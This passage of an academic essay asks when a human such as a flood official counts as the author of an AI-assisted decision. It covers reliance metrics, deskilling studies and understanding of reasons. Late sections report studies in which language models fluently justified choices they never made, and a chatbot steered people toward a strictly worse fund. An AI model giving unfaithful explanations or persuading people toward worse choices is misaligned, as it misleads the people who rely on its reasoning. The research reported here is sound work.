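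The same counts show that ResQu does not separate agreement from influence. When the judge did not see the advice, the ResQu formula gives a human share of 0.91. The correct share is 1, because advice the judge did not see cannot have contributed to the decision. When the judge saw the advice, the formula gives 0.83.

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report a similar trial with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges made the first bail decision from files alone, with no hearing, and were much stricter than the formula. In 52.7 per cent of all cases decided without the advice, judges imposed cash bail where the formula would have recommended release. With the advice, the figure was 46.1 per cent. Overall agreement with the formula rose from about 42 to about 48 per cent.

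The advice raised agreement by roughly six points in both trials, although when shown the advice, the Dane County judge agreed with it about three-quarters of the time and the Utah judges less than half the time. An agreement rate by itself is therefore a very poor guide to how much an AI system influences its users.

A trial like this takes planning and many cases, and the organisation must be willing to withhold advice that might be useful. The result is also an average, so it doesn't identify the defendants for whom the advice changed the decision. If the advice sometimes led the judge to decide against it, it changed more decisions than the 5.6 points indicate. Judges who see the advice in half their cases may also learn what it tends to recommend and decide the same way in the rest, which would make its influence look smaller than it is.

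A change in the decisions also does not show how the advice caused it. The Dane County printout included the defendant's age and criminal history along with the recommendation. The same shift could occur whether judges deferred to the recommendation or noticed an old conviction and thought about it.

Researchers can estimate what the AI changed by withholding its advice. To find out what the human changed, they need to know what would have happened without the human. If the recommendation would have taken effect automatically, the override rate directly measures how often the human changed the outcome. In Dane County, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 24.5 per cent of the cases in which the judge saw it.

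### Asking for the human's answer first

A cheaper approach is to have the person answer before seeing what the AI recommends. When the answer is a number, researchers can then calculate the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose the flood official first estimates that the basin would protect 60 homes. The system's estimate is 80, and she settles on 75. She has moved her estimate by 15 of the 20 homes that separated it from the system's, so the advice has a weight of 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she had stuck to 60 and 1 if she had adopted 80. It would be negative if she had gone below 60, and greater than 1 if she had gone above 80.

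If her first estimate had also been 80, the formula would divide by zero, so once again someone who already agreed gets no score. Averages can also mislead, because an office where half the staff ignore the advice and half adopt it has the same average, 0.5, as one where everyone splits the difference. A weight of 0.75 might mean that the official simply trusted the system, or that its advice reminded her of a street she had forgotten to count.

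A choice between a basin and a river wall has no halfway point, so it needs a different measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI. In 20 of them, people gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice. Some experimenters counted how often people ended up agreeing with the AI or switched after seeing its answer. Raees and Papangelis separate these counts from measures of whether people relied on the AI when they should have. One such measure, *relative AI reliance*, concerns people who start with a wrong answer and switch to correct advice. Another, *relative self-reliance*, concerns people who start with the right answer and keep it when the advice is wrong.

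Both of these require a known correct answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that the output of generative AI often has no fixed right answer, and that researchers have barely begun to develop measures for such output. This seriously limits the use of both for joint decisions, since nobody can mark plan B as correct. The participants were also novices in 20 of the 22 experiments, so the results may not apply to an official who has worked on floods for years.

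*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their first answer. This definition leaves out cases where the person already agreed with the AI, so people aren't penalised for agreeing.

They also distinguish relying on the AI too much or too little from relying on it in the wrong cases. Suppose the official and the system disagree on ten applications, and the system has the better answer in six. If she follows it in nine, she relies on it too much. If she follows it in six, her rate is ideal, but they may be the wrong six. She could also reach that rate by choosing six at random, without judging any of the applications. An auditor who checks only how often she follows the system would not notice either problem.

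A first answer is useful evidence even when these formulas give it no score. If the official wrote down plan B and her reasons for it before she saw the system's recommendation, it is no longer suspicious that the system also recommended B. But she could write this note only after the system had given her the four plans, so it would show that she chose B from those plans, not that she could have come up with them herself.

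### Working backwards from a single decision

After a single disastrous decision, there may be no long record to analyse and no chance to run a trial. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) extend their work to past events. They apply the original formula to the recorded frequencies when there is a series of similar decisions, and propose two new measures for a single decision.

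The first of these estimates how much of the relevant information came from the person. It compares three probabilities: one based only on the system's information, one based only on the person's, and one that combines the two as a perfectly rational person would. The human's share is larger when the combined probability is closer to the one based on her information:

Share of information = distance from the system's estimate / (distance from the system's estimate + distance from the human's estimate)

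Each distance is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have nothing in common.

One of their worked examples could describe a bank employee who checks fraud alerts. A fifth of the transactions are fraudulent, and the system flags one. The probability of fraud is 72 per cent based on the alert alone. The employee has strong evidence that the transaction is innocent, which by itself would put the probability at 1 per cent. Combining the two gives 8 per cent. The combined estimate is 0.58 away from the system's and 0.16 away from hers, so her share of the information is 79 per cent.

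The other measure rates how reasonable her action was by comparing its expected payoff with that of the best available action. It gives 1 for the best action and nearly 0 for a much worse one. Dismissing the alert gets a 1, even though the transaction turns out to be fraudulent.

This treats people who rightly agree with the AI better than ResQu does. If the employee's evidence and the system's evidence independently point to the same probability, her share is 0.5. But the calculation uses what a rational person would have concluded from the evidence, because investigators usually know what someone did but not what she was thinking. An employee who had the same evidence but dismissed the alert by tossing a coin would therefore also get 79 per cent for information and 1 for reasonableness.

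Qi, Schölkopf and Jin turn their comparison with a human working alone into a number. They use a structural causal model, which combines equations like Halpern and Pearl's with probabilities. The blameworthiness of bringing in the AI is the amount by which it raises the probability of a bad outcome:

Blameworthiness = max(0, P(bad outcome with the AI) − P(bad outcome with the human alone))

They then reduce this figure if the AI saves time or money. If an error was inevitable, meaning the human would also have made it alone, they hold her responsible only if the AI passed her the case for review. They assign the remaining errors to the AI and to whoever designed the mechanism for passing cases on.

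They tested this on a collection of chest X-rays, with a stronger image-recognition model standing in for the doctor. Together, the AI and the stand-in made 158 errors. The stand-in would have avoided 73 of them on its own. It would have made the other 85 too, but the AI had sent it only 2 of those for review. By their rule, the doctor is responsible for 2 of the 158 errors.

The method depends on knowing what the human would have decided alone. This is easy when the doctor is simulated by a program that anyone can rerun, but for a real doctor it requires either a record of her answer before she saw the AI's suggestion or a guess. As written, the definitions also excuse a doctor who was about to make the right diagnosis but changed her mind because of a wrong suggestion. The error counts against the AI and its designers because she would have avoided it alone, even though she reviewed the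 case and approved the wrong diagnosis.

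## Whether the human could have produced alternatives unaided

The unaided-ability criterion concerns the stage before the flood official chooses a plan, when someone has to come up with the options. Under this criterion, she is the author of the decision only if she could have produced acceptable options without the AI.

Psychologists have paid little attention to this stage. In *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) point out that most decision experiments give people a set of options, while in everyday life people are rarely handed a list to choose from. They define options as "representations of candidates for goal-directed actions". By this definition, the upstream basin was not an option for the official until somebody or something brought it to her mind, even if the town could easily have dug one. Replying in *Option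 generation in decision-making research*, Kolodny (2013) accepts the definition but objects that it doesn't explain how people generate options.

### Three versions of the criterion

The criterion could require that the official was able to come up with plan B specifically, with at least one acceptable plan, or with a range of plans good enough to judge the system's plans against.

The first version of the test is too strict. People often take good ideas from colleagues, journals and neighbouring towns, and the decision to adopt them is still theirs. A surgeon who reads about a new operation and decides that it suits her patient has made that decision, even if she couldn't have invented the operation. Who conceived an idea matters in patent law, but that criterion doesn't apply here because the official doesn't claim to have invented the basin.

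An official who has spent her career building river walls would pass the second version of the test, because she could have drawn up plan A alone. She can therefore reject the system's proposals and still have a plan. But being able to draw up plan A may not help her judge whether a basin is better than new drains.

The third version requires her to know enough about the alternatives that she would probably notice if the menu left out something important. For example, if she knows that some towns deal with floods by moving the lowest-lying houses, she would see that none of the four plans does this and could ask why. This version is vaguer than the other two and comes in degrees, but it is the one the main argument for the criterion supports.

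### The argument from the menu

The argument runs as follows:

1. The official is the author of the decision about how to protect the town only if she could have rejected the whole menu, and not just three of the plans on it.
2. She could have rejected the menu only if she could think of a plan that was not on it.
3. Without the AI, she could not have thought of one.
4. So she could not have rejected the menu, and her choice of B shows only how she ranks the plans she was given.

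The first premise is plausible because whoever writes a menu can control the choice without interfering with the chooser. Suppose the official ranks B first, then D, A and C. Someone who wants the town to build plan A, the river wall, only has to leave B and D off the menu. The official will then pick A freely and for her usual reasons.

The second premise is weaker. A person can reject every option on a menu because none meets her standards. An official who knows nothing about rivers may still insist that the hospital stay open during a flood, and she can send back four plans that fail to achieve this without having a fifth in mind. But a standard helps only when every option falls short of it. If all four plans keep the hospital open and a missing plan would do so at half the cost, her standard gives her no reason to reject them.

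Even if the third premise is true, it doesn't follow that she had no alternatives. She could have asked the county engineer or found out what the next town did. The argument works only if she had no source of alternatives besides the AI, which is much less common than being unable to design flood defences alone.

Even if all the premises hold, the choice of B over A, C and D is still hers, but she did not decide that the town should choose from those four options.

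### Ministers and illustrators

Government ministers often choose from options that civil servants have drafted. A new transport minister may know nothing about railways and be unable to write a workable rail plan, yet people don't usually conclude that the civil servants made her decision. If authorship required the ability to produce the options unaided, many ministerial decisions would belong to someone else.

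A defender of the criterion could accept this and say that such ministers just sign what their departments want. But most ministers also hear about other options from the opposition, lobbyists, newspapers and their own political advisers, and can tell their departments to develop one. If a minister heard only from her department and had no ideas of her own, we would have the same doubt about her as about the flood official. The example therefore counts against requiring her to produce the alternatives unaided, though it still allows a requirement that she have some.

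A children's author who cannot draw can still look at her illustrator's dragon and say that it should seem lonelier. The decision to put the drawing in the book is hers, even though she could not have produced one acceptable picture herself. She can judge the drawing because many of a picture's faults are visible in it. A flood plan is harder to judge this way because the page describing the basin would look the same whether or not a better plan existed.

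Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one recent task they had done with AI that felt like their own work and one that did not, and to say whether they could have done each without AI. For the task that felt like their own, 42 per cent answered "definitely yes", compared with 63 per cent for the other. One technology executive had used AI to turn their own novels into graphic novels, which they definitely could not have done without it, and felt the same as if they had hired a human artist.

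These results don't support the idea that people feel that work is their own only if they could have done it unaided. But the evidence is thin. Only 52 people completed the survey, and Wei and colleagues recruited them through professional networks, social media and university mailing lists, so the sample leaned towards highly educated people who use AI heavily. The respondents also picked the tasks, and those they disowned were often chores, such as routine emails, that they could easily have done but didn't care about. They may therefore have felt less ownership of work they could have done unaided because easy tasks are often dull.

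Wei and colleagues ask whether people feel that work they couldn't have produced is theirs mainly when they are good at evaluating it, as an art critic can be without being an artist. Some of the comments fit this idea, since respondents disowned work they could not understand or assess. But checking the output was not enough to make it feel like theirs. One respondent wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge."

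### Who proposed and who chose

Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026) built a language model for research and engineering with the help of AI agents. Their paper, *Atria Dawn*, analyses 769 task records from 56 participants. For many decisions, the participants reported who had proposed the chosen option and who had made the final choice, so the records show how often people chose from options that an AI supplied.

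Across 567 decisions about methods or parameters, AI proposed the option in 64.6 per cent and humans made the final choice in 85.5 per cent. The first figure appears to combine the 55.4 per cent of decisions in which a human selected an AI proposal with the 9.2 per cent in which AI both proposed the option and made the final choice. If so, AI had proposed about two-thirds of the options that humans chose.

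For decisions about goals or scope, by contrast, AI proposed only 16.9 per cent of the options, and humans made 93.4 per cent of the final choices. Most of the agents' proposals were variations within a direction that a researcher had already set. A flood official would be in a similar position if she had decided to put homes first and store water upstream, and left the system to work out where the basin should go. She would need much less unaided ability to be the author of that decision, because the important alternatives had come up before the AI was involved.

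Participants also rated 151 of 455 completed tasks as infeasible without AI. Humans selected the final goal in 144 of these, or 95.4 per cent. These figures don't show whether the participants could have made those decisions, or come up with other goals, unaided. Participants were judging whether they could have completed their part of the work without AI, to the same standard and with the same resources. A researcher may think of five good experiments and have no time to run any of them. The 144 tasks also include cases in which a human selected a goal that the AI had proposed.

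All these figures are self-reported by participants. People building an AI model may remember having more control than they did, or may give the AI too much credit. *Atria Dawn* also warns that consulting more AI agents may not produce independent alternatives. Agents can share assumptions and therefore blind spots, so several may all fail to suggest moving the houses.

### Whether the AI could be part of her mind

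The criterion assumes a clear boundary between what the official can do alone and what she can do with help. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers challenged this boundary in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They described Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and is therefore part of his mind. If an AI system could be part of the official's mind in the same way, testing her without it would be like testing Otto without his notebook.

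*Reclaim your extended mind* quotes the four conditions that Otto's notebook meets. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, he automatically endorses what he finds, and the information is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. Clark expects AI to qualify too, and says in an interview quoted by Downes (2025) that people will soon "routinely extend" their minds with more personalised AI.

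The official might consult her system every day and find it easy to use, which would satisfy the first two conditions. But plan B fails the fourth, because she had never considered a basin before the system proposed one. A supporter of the extended mind could drop that condition, since people hold many beliefs that they never consciously adopted. The third condition then becomes a problem, because an official who automatically endorses whatever the system recommends would meet it fully while only rubber-stamping. Automatic endorsement is harmless for Otto because he made up his mind when he wrote the note, which the official never did about the basin.

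The comparison with Otto works better for a system that stores the official's own ideas. If she sketched a basin in 2019 and the system reminded her of it, it would be odd to say that she couldn't have come up with the plan just because she had forgotten it. When the system supplies new ideas, it can be hard to tell whether it is extending her mind or replacing its work. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, accept that thinking can extend into tools but still argue that generative AI risks making students less mentally active.

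According to New Scientist, Clark has a related concern that people who extend their minds with generative AI are making themselves vulnerable if the service becomes unavailable.

### Ability that fades with use

The official might have been able to draw up flood plans when the town bought the system but not after five years of using it. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software. Once introduced, the software was on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months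 after.

Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations. Afterwards they found one in 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study did not randomise doctors' exposure to AI, so something else may have changed over those months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections, which are that the patients in the two periods differed, that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly. Budzyń and colleagues did adjust for patients' age and sex, and the association with AI exposure remained.

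A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of detection software, over 5,013 colonoscopies. This table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
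|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after the software was removed differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it. Any loss may therefore disappear once people stop using the system. That would not help the flood official, who uses hers every week. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing measurable from the software, so they may never have relied on it much.

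AI may help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees taught with computer-aided detection did better in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews the evidence on doctors and concludes that it doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

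Randomised experiments outside medicine give firmer evidence of a short-term effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 585 people who worked on fraction problems in a session of about 15 minutes. Some had an AI assistant for eleven problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 77 per cent for people who never had AI.

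How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who mainly asked it for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent. The participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result in high school mathematics. Students whose AI tool would solve practice problems for them did worse on a later test than students who had practised without AI, while those whose tool acted more like a tutor did no worse. An AI system that asked the official for her own ideas and criticised them might therefore preserve more of her ability than one that gave her four finished plans.

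None of these studies measured whether people could come up with options. A doctor looking for polyps and a person adding fractions both have a correct answer to find, whereas the official has to work out what could be done. Cash and colleagues distinguish learned skills, which fade without practice, from basic abilities such as working memory, which may be more resilient. Designing flood defences is a learned skill, so it would probably fade too, but this is an inference from other skills.

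### Measuring unaided ability

The most direct measurement is to give the official the river records, the maps and the budget, and have her list every plan she thinks worth considering before she consults the AI. The order matters because AI suggestions can make people fixate on the ideas they have just seen, a risk that *Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation* notes. In Sánchez's idea of well-calibrated reliance on AI, doctors likewise form their own hypotheses before consulting the system.

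Specialists who don't know where each plan came from can then pick out the acceptable ones and group them by type. In an invented example, they find six acceptable types among the plans from the official, the system and two outside engineers. The system proposed four of the six. The official proposed two, one of which was not on the system's menu. A colleague proposed three, all of them on the menu. The colleague covered more of the acceptable types, but the official, unlike the colleague, could have pointed out that the menu lacked one. An auditor should therefore look at which plans a person wrote down, as well as how many.

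A short list may reflect a lack of effort rather than a lack of ability. If the official knows that the system will give her four polished plans in ten minutes, she has little reason to think hard about her own. She would have more reason to try if she had to do some of the work without the system.

Periodic unaided trials, in which the AI is switched off for some cases, test whether a person could have produced alternatives alone. A record of good decisions made with AI is no substitute. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which they could ask an AI for help. Their performance with the AI systematically overestimated how well they did later without it. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but people chose whether to ask, so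 the help itself may not explain the difference.

A trial needs many cases to detect a modest decline. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,376 colonoscopies in each phase to detect a change in the detection rate from 30 to 35 per cent. The flood official decides several hundred applications for flood doors a year, so a trial on those would detect only a large drop in her accuracy. It would also test her ability to judge applications rather than to come up with plans. She could practise planning on past floods in other towns, much as pilots practise in simulators, and specialists could compare her plans from one year to the next.

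### A person's ability and a particular decision

The main objection to the criterion is that a person may be able to produce alternatives without using that ability in the decision whose authorship is in question. Suppose the official is a former hydraulic engineer who could have drawn up ten good plans, but she approves plan B without opening the file. She passes every version of the test, even though her ability played no part in her decision.

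Her successor has no engineering background and could not have produced any of the plans. She spends a week on them, asking what each would mean for the hospital, walking around the eastern district, and having the system redesign the basin to spare a farm. Then she approves the new version. She fails the test but has a much better claim than her predecessor to have made the decision. Being able to produce the plans unaided is therefore not sufficient for authorship, and it isn't necessary for being the author of a choice among the plans on offer.

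A defender of this test could reply that a person must use the ability, so the author is someone who compared plan B with an alternative of her own. This would exclude the engineer who never opened the file. But it makes the ability itself unimportant, because the comparison would be just as good if the county engineer had supplied the alternative. Authorship would then depend on whether the person who approved plan B had a serious alternative in mind at the time.

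The ability to think of alternatives is still evidence that someone had some in mind when deciding, since people who can think of them are more likely to have done so. But an unaided trial in March, which shows what the official could do then, is less informative about her approval of plan B than a list of plans she wrote on the morning she opened the flood file. The list shows which alternatives she had already thought of before she approved the plan.

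## Whether the human understands the rationale

An official may have three other plans in mind when she approves plan B and still not know why B is better than the others. The understanding criterion requires her to understand this rationale.

Understanding the rationale is different from understanding how the system computed its recommendation. If the system is a neural network, an engineer could show the official how its layers turn river records into a score for each plan, and the official still wouldn't know whether the basin scored higher than the new drains because it protects more homes or because the town can finish it before winter. She could learn from a single page that the basin protects 80 homes and the drains 70 for the same money, without knowing anything about neural networks.

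To be the author of the choice, the official has to understand the plans but not the network, whatever the law may require of reviewers. The choice is hers because it shows what she treats as a reason for choosing one plan over another, and that doesn't depend on how the network does its calculations. Someone in the town should still know how the system works, because they might notice that it has read feet as metres, but that person doesn't have to be the official.

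### What someone who understands can do

The philosopher Alison Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, treats understanding why something is so as a set of abilities. In her example, a trustworthy friend tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. She may now know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. Hills was writing about morality, but her list carries over to flood defences. An official who understands why plan B is best can:

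- follow someone else's explanation of why it is best
- explain this in her own words
- work out that B is best from the facts about the four plans
- reach the right conclusion when the facts are similar but not the same
- give the right reasons when someone tells her that B is best
- give the right reasons when someone tells her which plan is best in a similar case.

If she had only memorised the system's page of reasons, she could follow the explanation and perhaps reword it, but she couldn't work out what the town should do if the basin held half as much water.

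Some philosophers reply that understanding is just a large amount of knowledge, including knowledge of why other explanations fail, so a thorough enough briefing could pass it on. This dispute matters little here because, on either view, a recommendation alone is not enough, and the official would show that she understood by giving the same answers.

Hills's account is too strict for authorship in one respect. A person can understand why B is best only if B is best, but the official who chose B because of a forged soil survey still made that choice. Authorship can therefore require only that she sees how the considerations would support B if they were true.

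The account may require too little in another respect. If the official can fully explain why the basin protects the most homes per dollar but has never questioned that measure, she understands the ranking but not why the town should act on it.

### The argument for reason explanations

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people who act on AI recommendations often need to know the system's reasons. They imagine Herbert, a hiring manager whose system recommends rejecting April, a Black woman. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

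1. When an AI-supported decision wrongs someone, it should be possible to hold a person responsible for it.
2. Developers and buyers often cannot foresee a particular bad recommendation, so that person often has to be whoever makes the final decision.
3. A person is directly responsible for a decision only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, under the description that matters.
4. If she disagrees with the system and her own reasons are not conclusive, she cannot know this without an explanation of the recommendation.
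5. If she agrees with the system, or already has conclusive reasons, the recommendation is pointless.
6. So wherever the recommendation is useful, she needs an explanation in order to be responsible.

What Herbert is responsible for depends largely on how his act is described. He knows that he is rejecting April. If the system marked her down for her race and gender and he has no way to find out, he doesn't know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is then not responsible for the discrimination, though he may be responsible for the rejection.

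To support the fourth premise, they suppose that Herbert puts April among his top three applicants and the system does not. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her mix of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so it would be arbitrary for him to side with either the system or himself.

They also argue that the explanation should give reasons, including the weight and role of each. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system might treat the bribe as cancelling the credit for her degree, as a sign of poor character, or both. If Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he doesn't know which of these judgments to check.

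Baum and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean accountability. But their third premise also helps with authorship, because what the official understands affects which decision we can call hers. If she doesn't know that the basin will flood a farm, she can be the author of the choice to build the basin but not of a choice to sacrifice the farm.

The fifth premise is the weakest. A second opinion that agrees with the official's gives her some reason to be more confident, and nobody knows beforehand when the two will agree. The fourth premise is also too strong. Even an unexplained disagreement could lead her to recheck the river records, where she might find her own mistake. And if she knows that the system is usually right when they differ, following it isn't arbitrary.

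### Trusting an expert

People often make decisions on the advice of experts whose reasoning they couldn't reproduce. A patient who agrees to a heart operation may not know why the surgeon prefers one valve to another, yet the decision to have the operation seems to be hers. If so, perhaps the choice of B can be the official's own even if the official chose it because a reliable system recommended it.

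Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can sometimes settle a disagreement. But they point out that the person and the system may have equally good records, and that for some tasks, such as picking the best applicant, it is hard to tell who did well. It is also hard to tell in flood defence, because the town builds one plan and never learns how the other three would have performed.

The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) defends trust more broadly. It grants that understanding has a value that knowledge taken on someone's word lacks, but denies that this makes it bad to trust reliable testimony. The official may likewise be right to rely on the system, but whether the choice of B is hers is a separate question. The cheese factory operator was right to trust his alerts, but they still determined which tanks he flushed.

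The patient's case supports a narrower claim. She takes the surgeon's word about the valve and the odds, but she usually knows what the operation is for, what could go wrong and what her life would be like without it, and she weighs these things herself. If the surgeon had told her only that she should have the operation, and she had agreed, she would be the author of a decision to trust him.

The official can accept the estimate of 80 homes on trust, but if she also accepts on trust that 80 homes matter more than the shops in the centre, she is deferring on the choice itself. The two kinds of trust aren't always easy to separate, because a figure can contain a value judgment. To produce the estimate, somebody had to decide whether a house counts as protected if water reaches the doorstep once in fifty years.

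### When the stated reasons did not produce the recommendation

Baum and colleagues want explanations to cite information that contributed to the recommendation, not confabulations, which are plausible reasons that had no part in it. They accept that this is difficult with neural networks. One technique they discuss is to build a simpler model that gives much the same answers in similar cases, and to take the reasons from that model. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, warn that such approximations can be incomplete or even misleading.

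A language model can explain its answer fluently, but the reasons it gives may not be what led it to that answer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifteen models to pick the better of two AI-written responses, then told each model that it had picked the other one and asked it to explain why. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first rejected a response as "unhelpful and repetitive". After Wu told the model that it had preferred that response, it praised the same text as focused, clear and relevant.

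Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false account of their choice in at most 1.5 per cent of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33 per cent. Some models seem to have caught the error only by rereading the reasons they had already written. When Wu had them first state their choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. The rate rose significantly in four models, while six still caught almost every error.

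A model that explains a choice it didn't make cannot be reporting what led to that choice. But Wu prompted these explanations with a falsehood, so his figures don't measure how often a model's ordinary explanations are unfaithful. He also cites research in which experimenters inserted concepts into models' internal processing. Even the best model detected them only 20 per cent of the time.

The official can still be the author of the decision when the system's explanation is unfaithful. Suppose the system recommended the basin because most of the towns in its training data had built one, and then produced a page about homes. If the page is accurate and she picks B for the sake of the homes, that is her reason, whatever produced the recommendation. Similarly, a colleague who backs a plan out of vanity can still give good arguments for it.

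She does lose one way to tell when the system has gone wrong. That loss is serious for Herbert, because an invented explanation could hide the discrimination, and he would again not know what he was doing.

### People who justify choices they never made

People confabulate too. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

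Participants noticed the switch at the time in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Even when they had unlimited time and the faces looked very different, they noticed no more than 27 per cent of switches. Including switches they reported only afterwards raised the overall figure to at most 26 per cent. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice choice blindness.

Raters who didn't know which photographs the experimenter had switched found the explanations for the switched photographs just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some participants cited features that only the face they had rejected had. A few gave a reason that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as praising a smile when the woman in the switched photograph looked solemn.

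Wu ran a similar experiment with text. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses. Four times each, the page that asked for their reasons showed the response they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They detected 9 per cent of these swaps. They had to rely on memory because the page no longer showed the two responses side by side. According to Wu, people detect between 33 and 50 per cent of swaps in experiments on moral and political attitudes, which they are more likely to have thought about beforehand.

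Wu's participants judged AI text and those in the other experiment judged faces, so neither experiment involved people approving an AI's advice. An official who had spent a week on the flood plans would probably notice if the file wrongly said she had chosen the river wall, but one who had skimmed them for four minutes might defend the wall as if she had chosen it.

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) doubt that people are really blind to the switch. In two experiments with 64 people in total, participants' pupils widened when they saw a swapped image, whether or not they reported it. Participants also failed to report some swaps they had noticed. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people were more likely to speak up when the experimenter seemed unreliable.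 Many participants may therefore just be going along with an experimenter who seems competent.

This is reassuring about how well people know their own minds, but it doesn't make a fluent explanation better evidence of authorship. People who noticed the switch and kept quiet still gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The official could do the same if the file recorded B as her choice, and months later she might also misremember whose idea the basin was.

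### Whether explanations improve judgment

Experiments suggest that explanations can make people more willing to accept an AI's recommendation without making them better at judging it. So an auditor who checks only that an official read the AI's reasons may not learn whether the official understood them.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 26 people predict incomes and classify biographies with an AI's help. Explanations that scored how much each feature contributed to a prediction did not improve people's decisions and increased their reliance on wrong predictions. Explanations that showed two similar past cases, with the AI's prediction and the right answer for each, reduced over-reliance and helped people do better than either they or the AI did alone.

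By analogy, the official might learn more from two towns that dug basins, one where the system had predicted the result well and one where it had not, than from a list of weights. However, the sample was small, and most participants had much experience with machine learning.

Matschak and colleagues asked 200 people to judge, with advice from an AI, whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The researchers made half of the AI's recommendations wrong, and about half of the participants also saw how the car's features had affected the AI's answer. On average, people abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice on 1.0 of the twelve cars and corrected a wrong judgment on only 0.6.

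Participants who found the AI's reasoning clearer were less likely to switch to a wrong answer, after controlling for how much they trusted the AI and how responsible they held it. But they also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more switches to wrong answers. Overall, participants who felt they could see how the AI worked switched more often to both wrong and right answers.

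The study provides more evidence about the feeling of understanding than about explanations. Matschak and colleagues controlled who received an explanation, but not who found the AI clear. The correlation between receiving an explanation and switching to a wrong answer was 0.105, too weak to distinguish from chance with 200 people.

A chatbot can also talk people into a plainly worse choice. In an experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share of participants choosing it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30. Human advisers given a financial incentive also swayed participants, but significantly less.

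Unlike the funds, the flood plans include no option that is strictly better, so the official would find it harder to notice that the system had steered her to the wrong choice. The system may be especially likely to influence how she weighs homes against shops. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) suggests that an AI's reasoned justifications influence people's moral judgments because they make the AI seem unbiased and ethically informed.

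The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 adults on four well-known biases, including the sunk cost fallacy. It found that AI advice could make people less biased, depending on the bias and on how the AI gave the advice.

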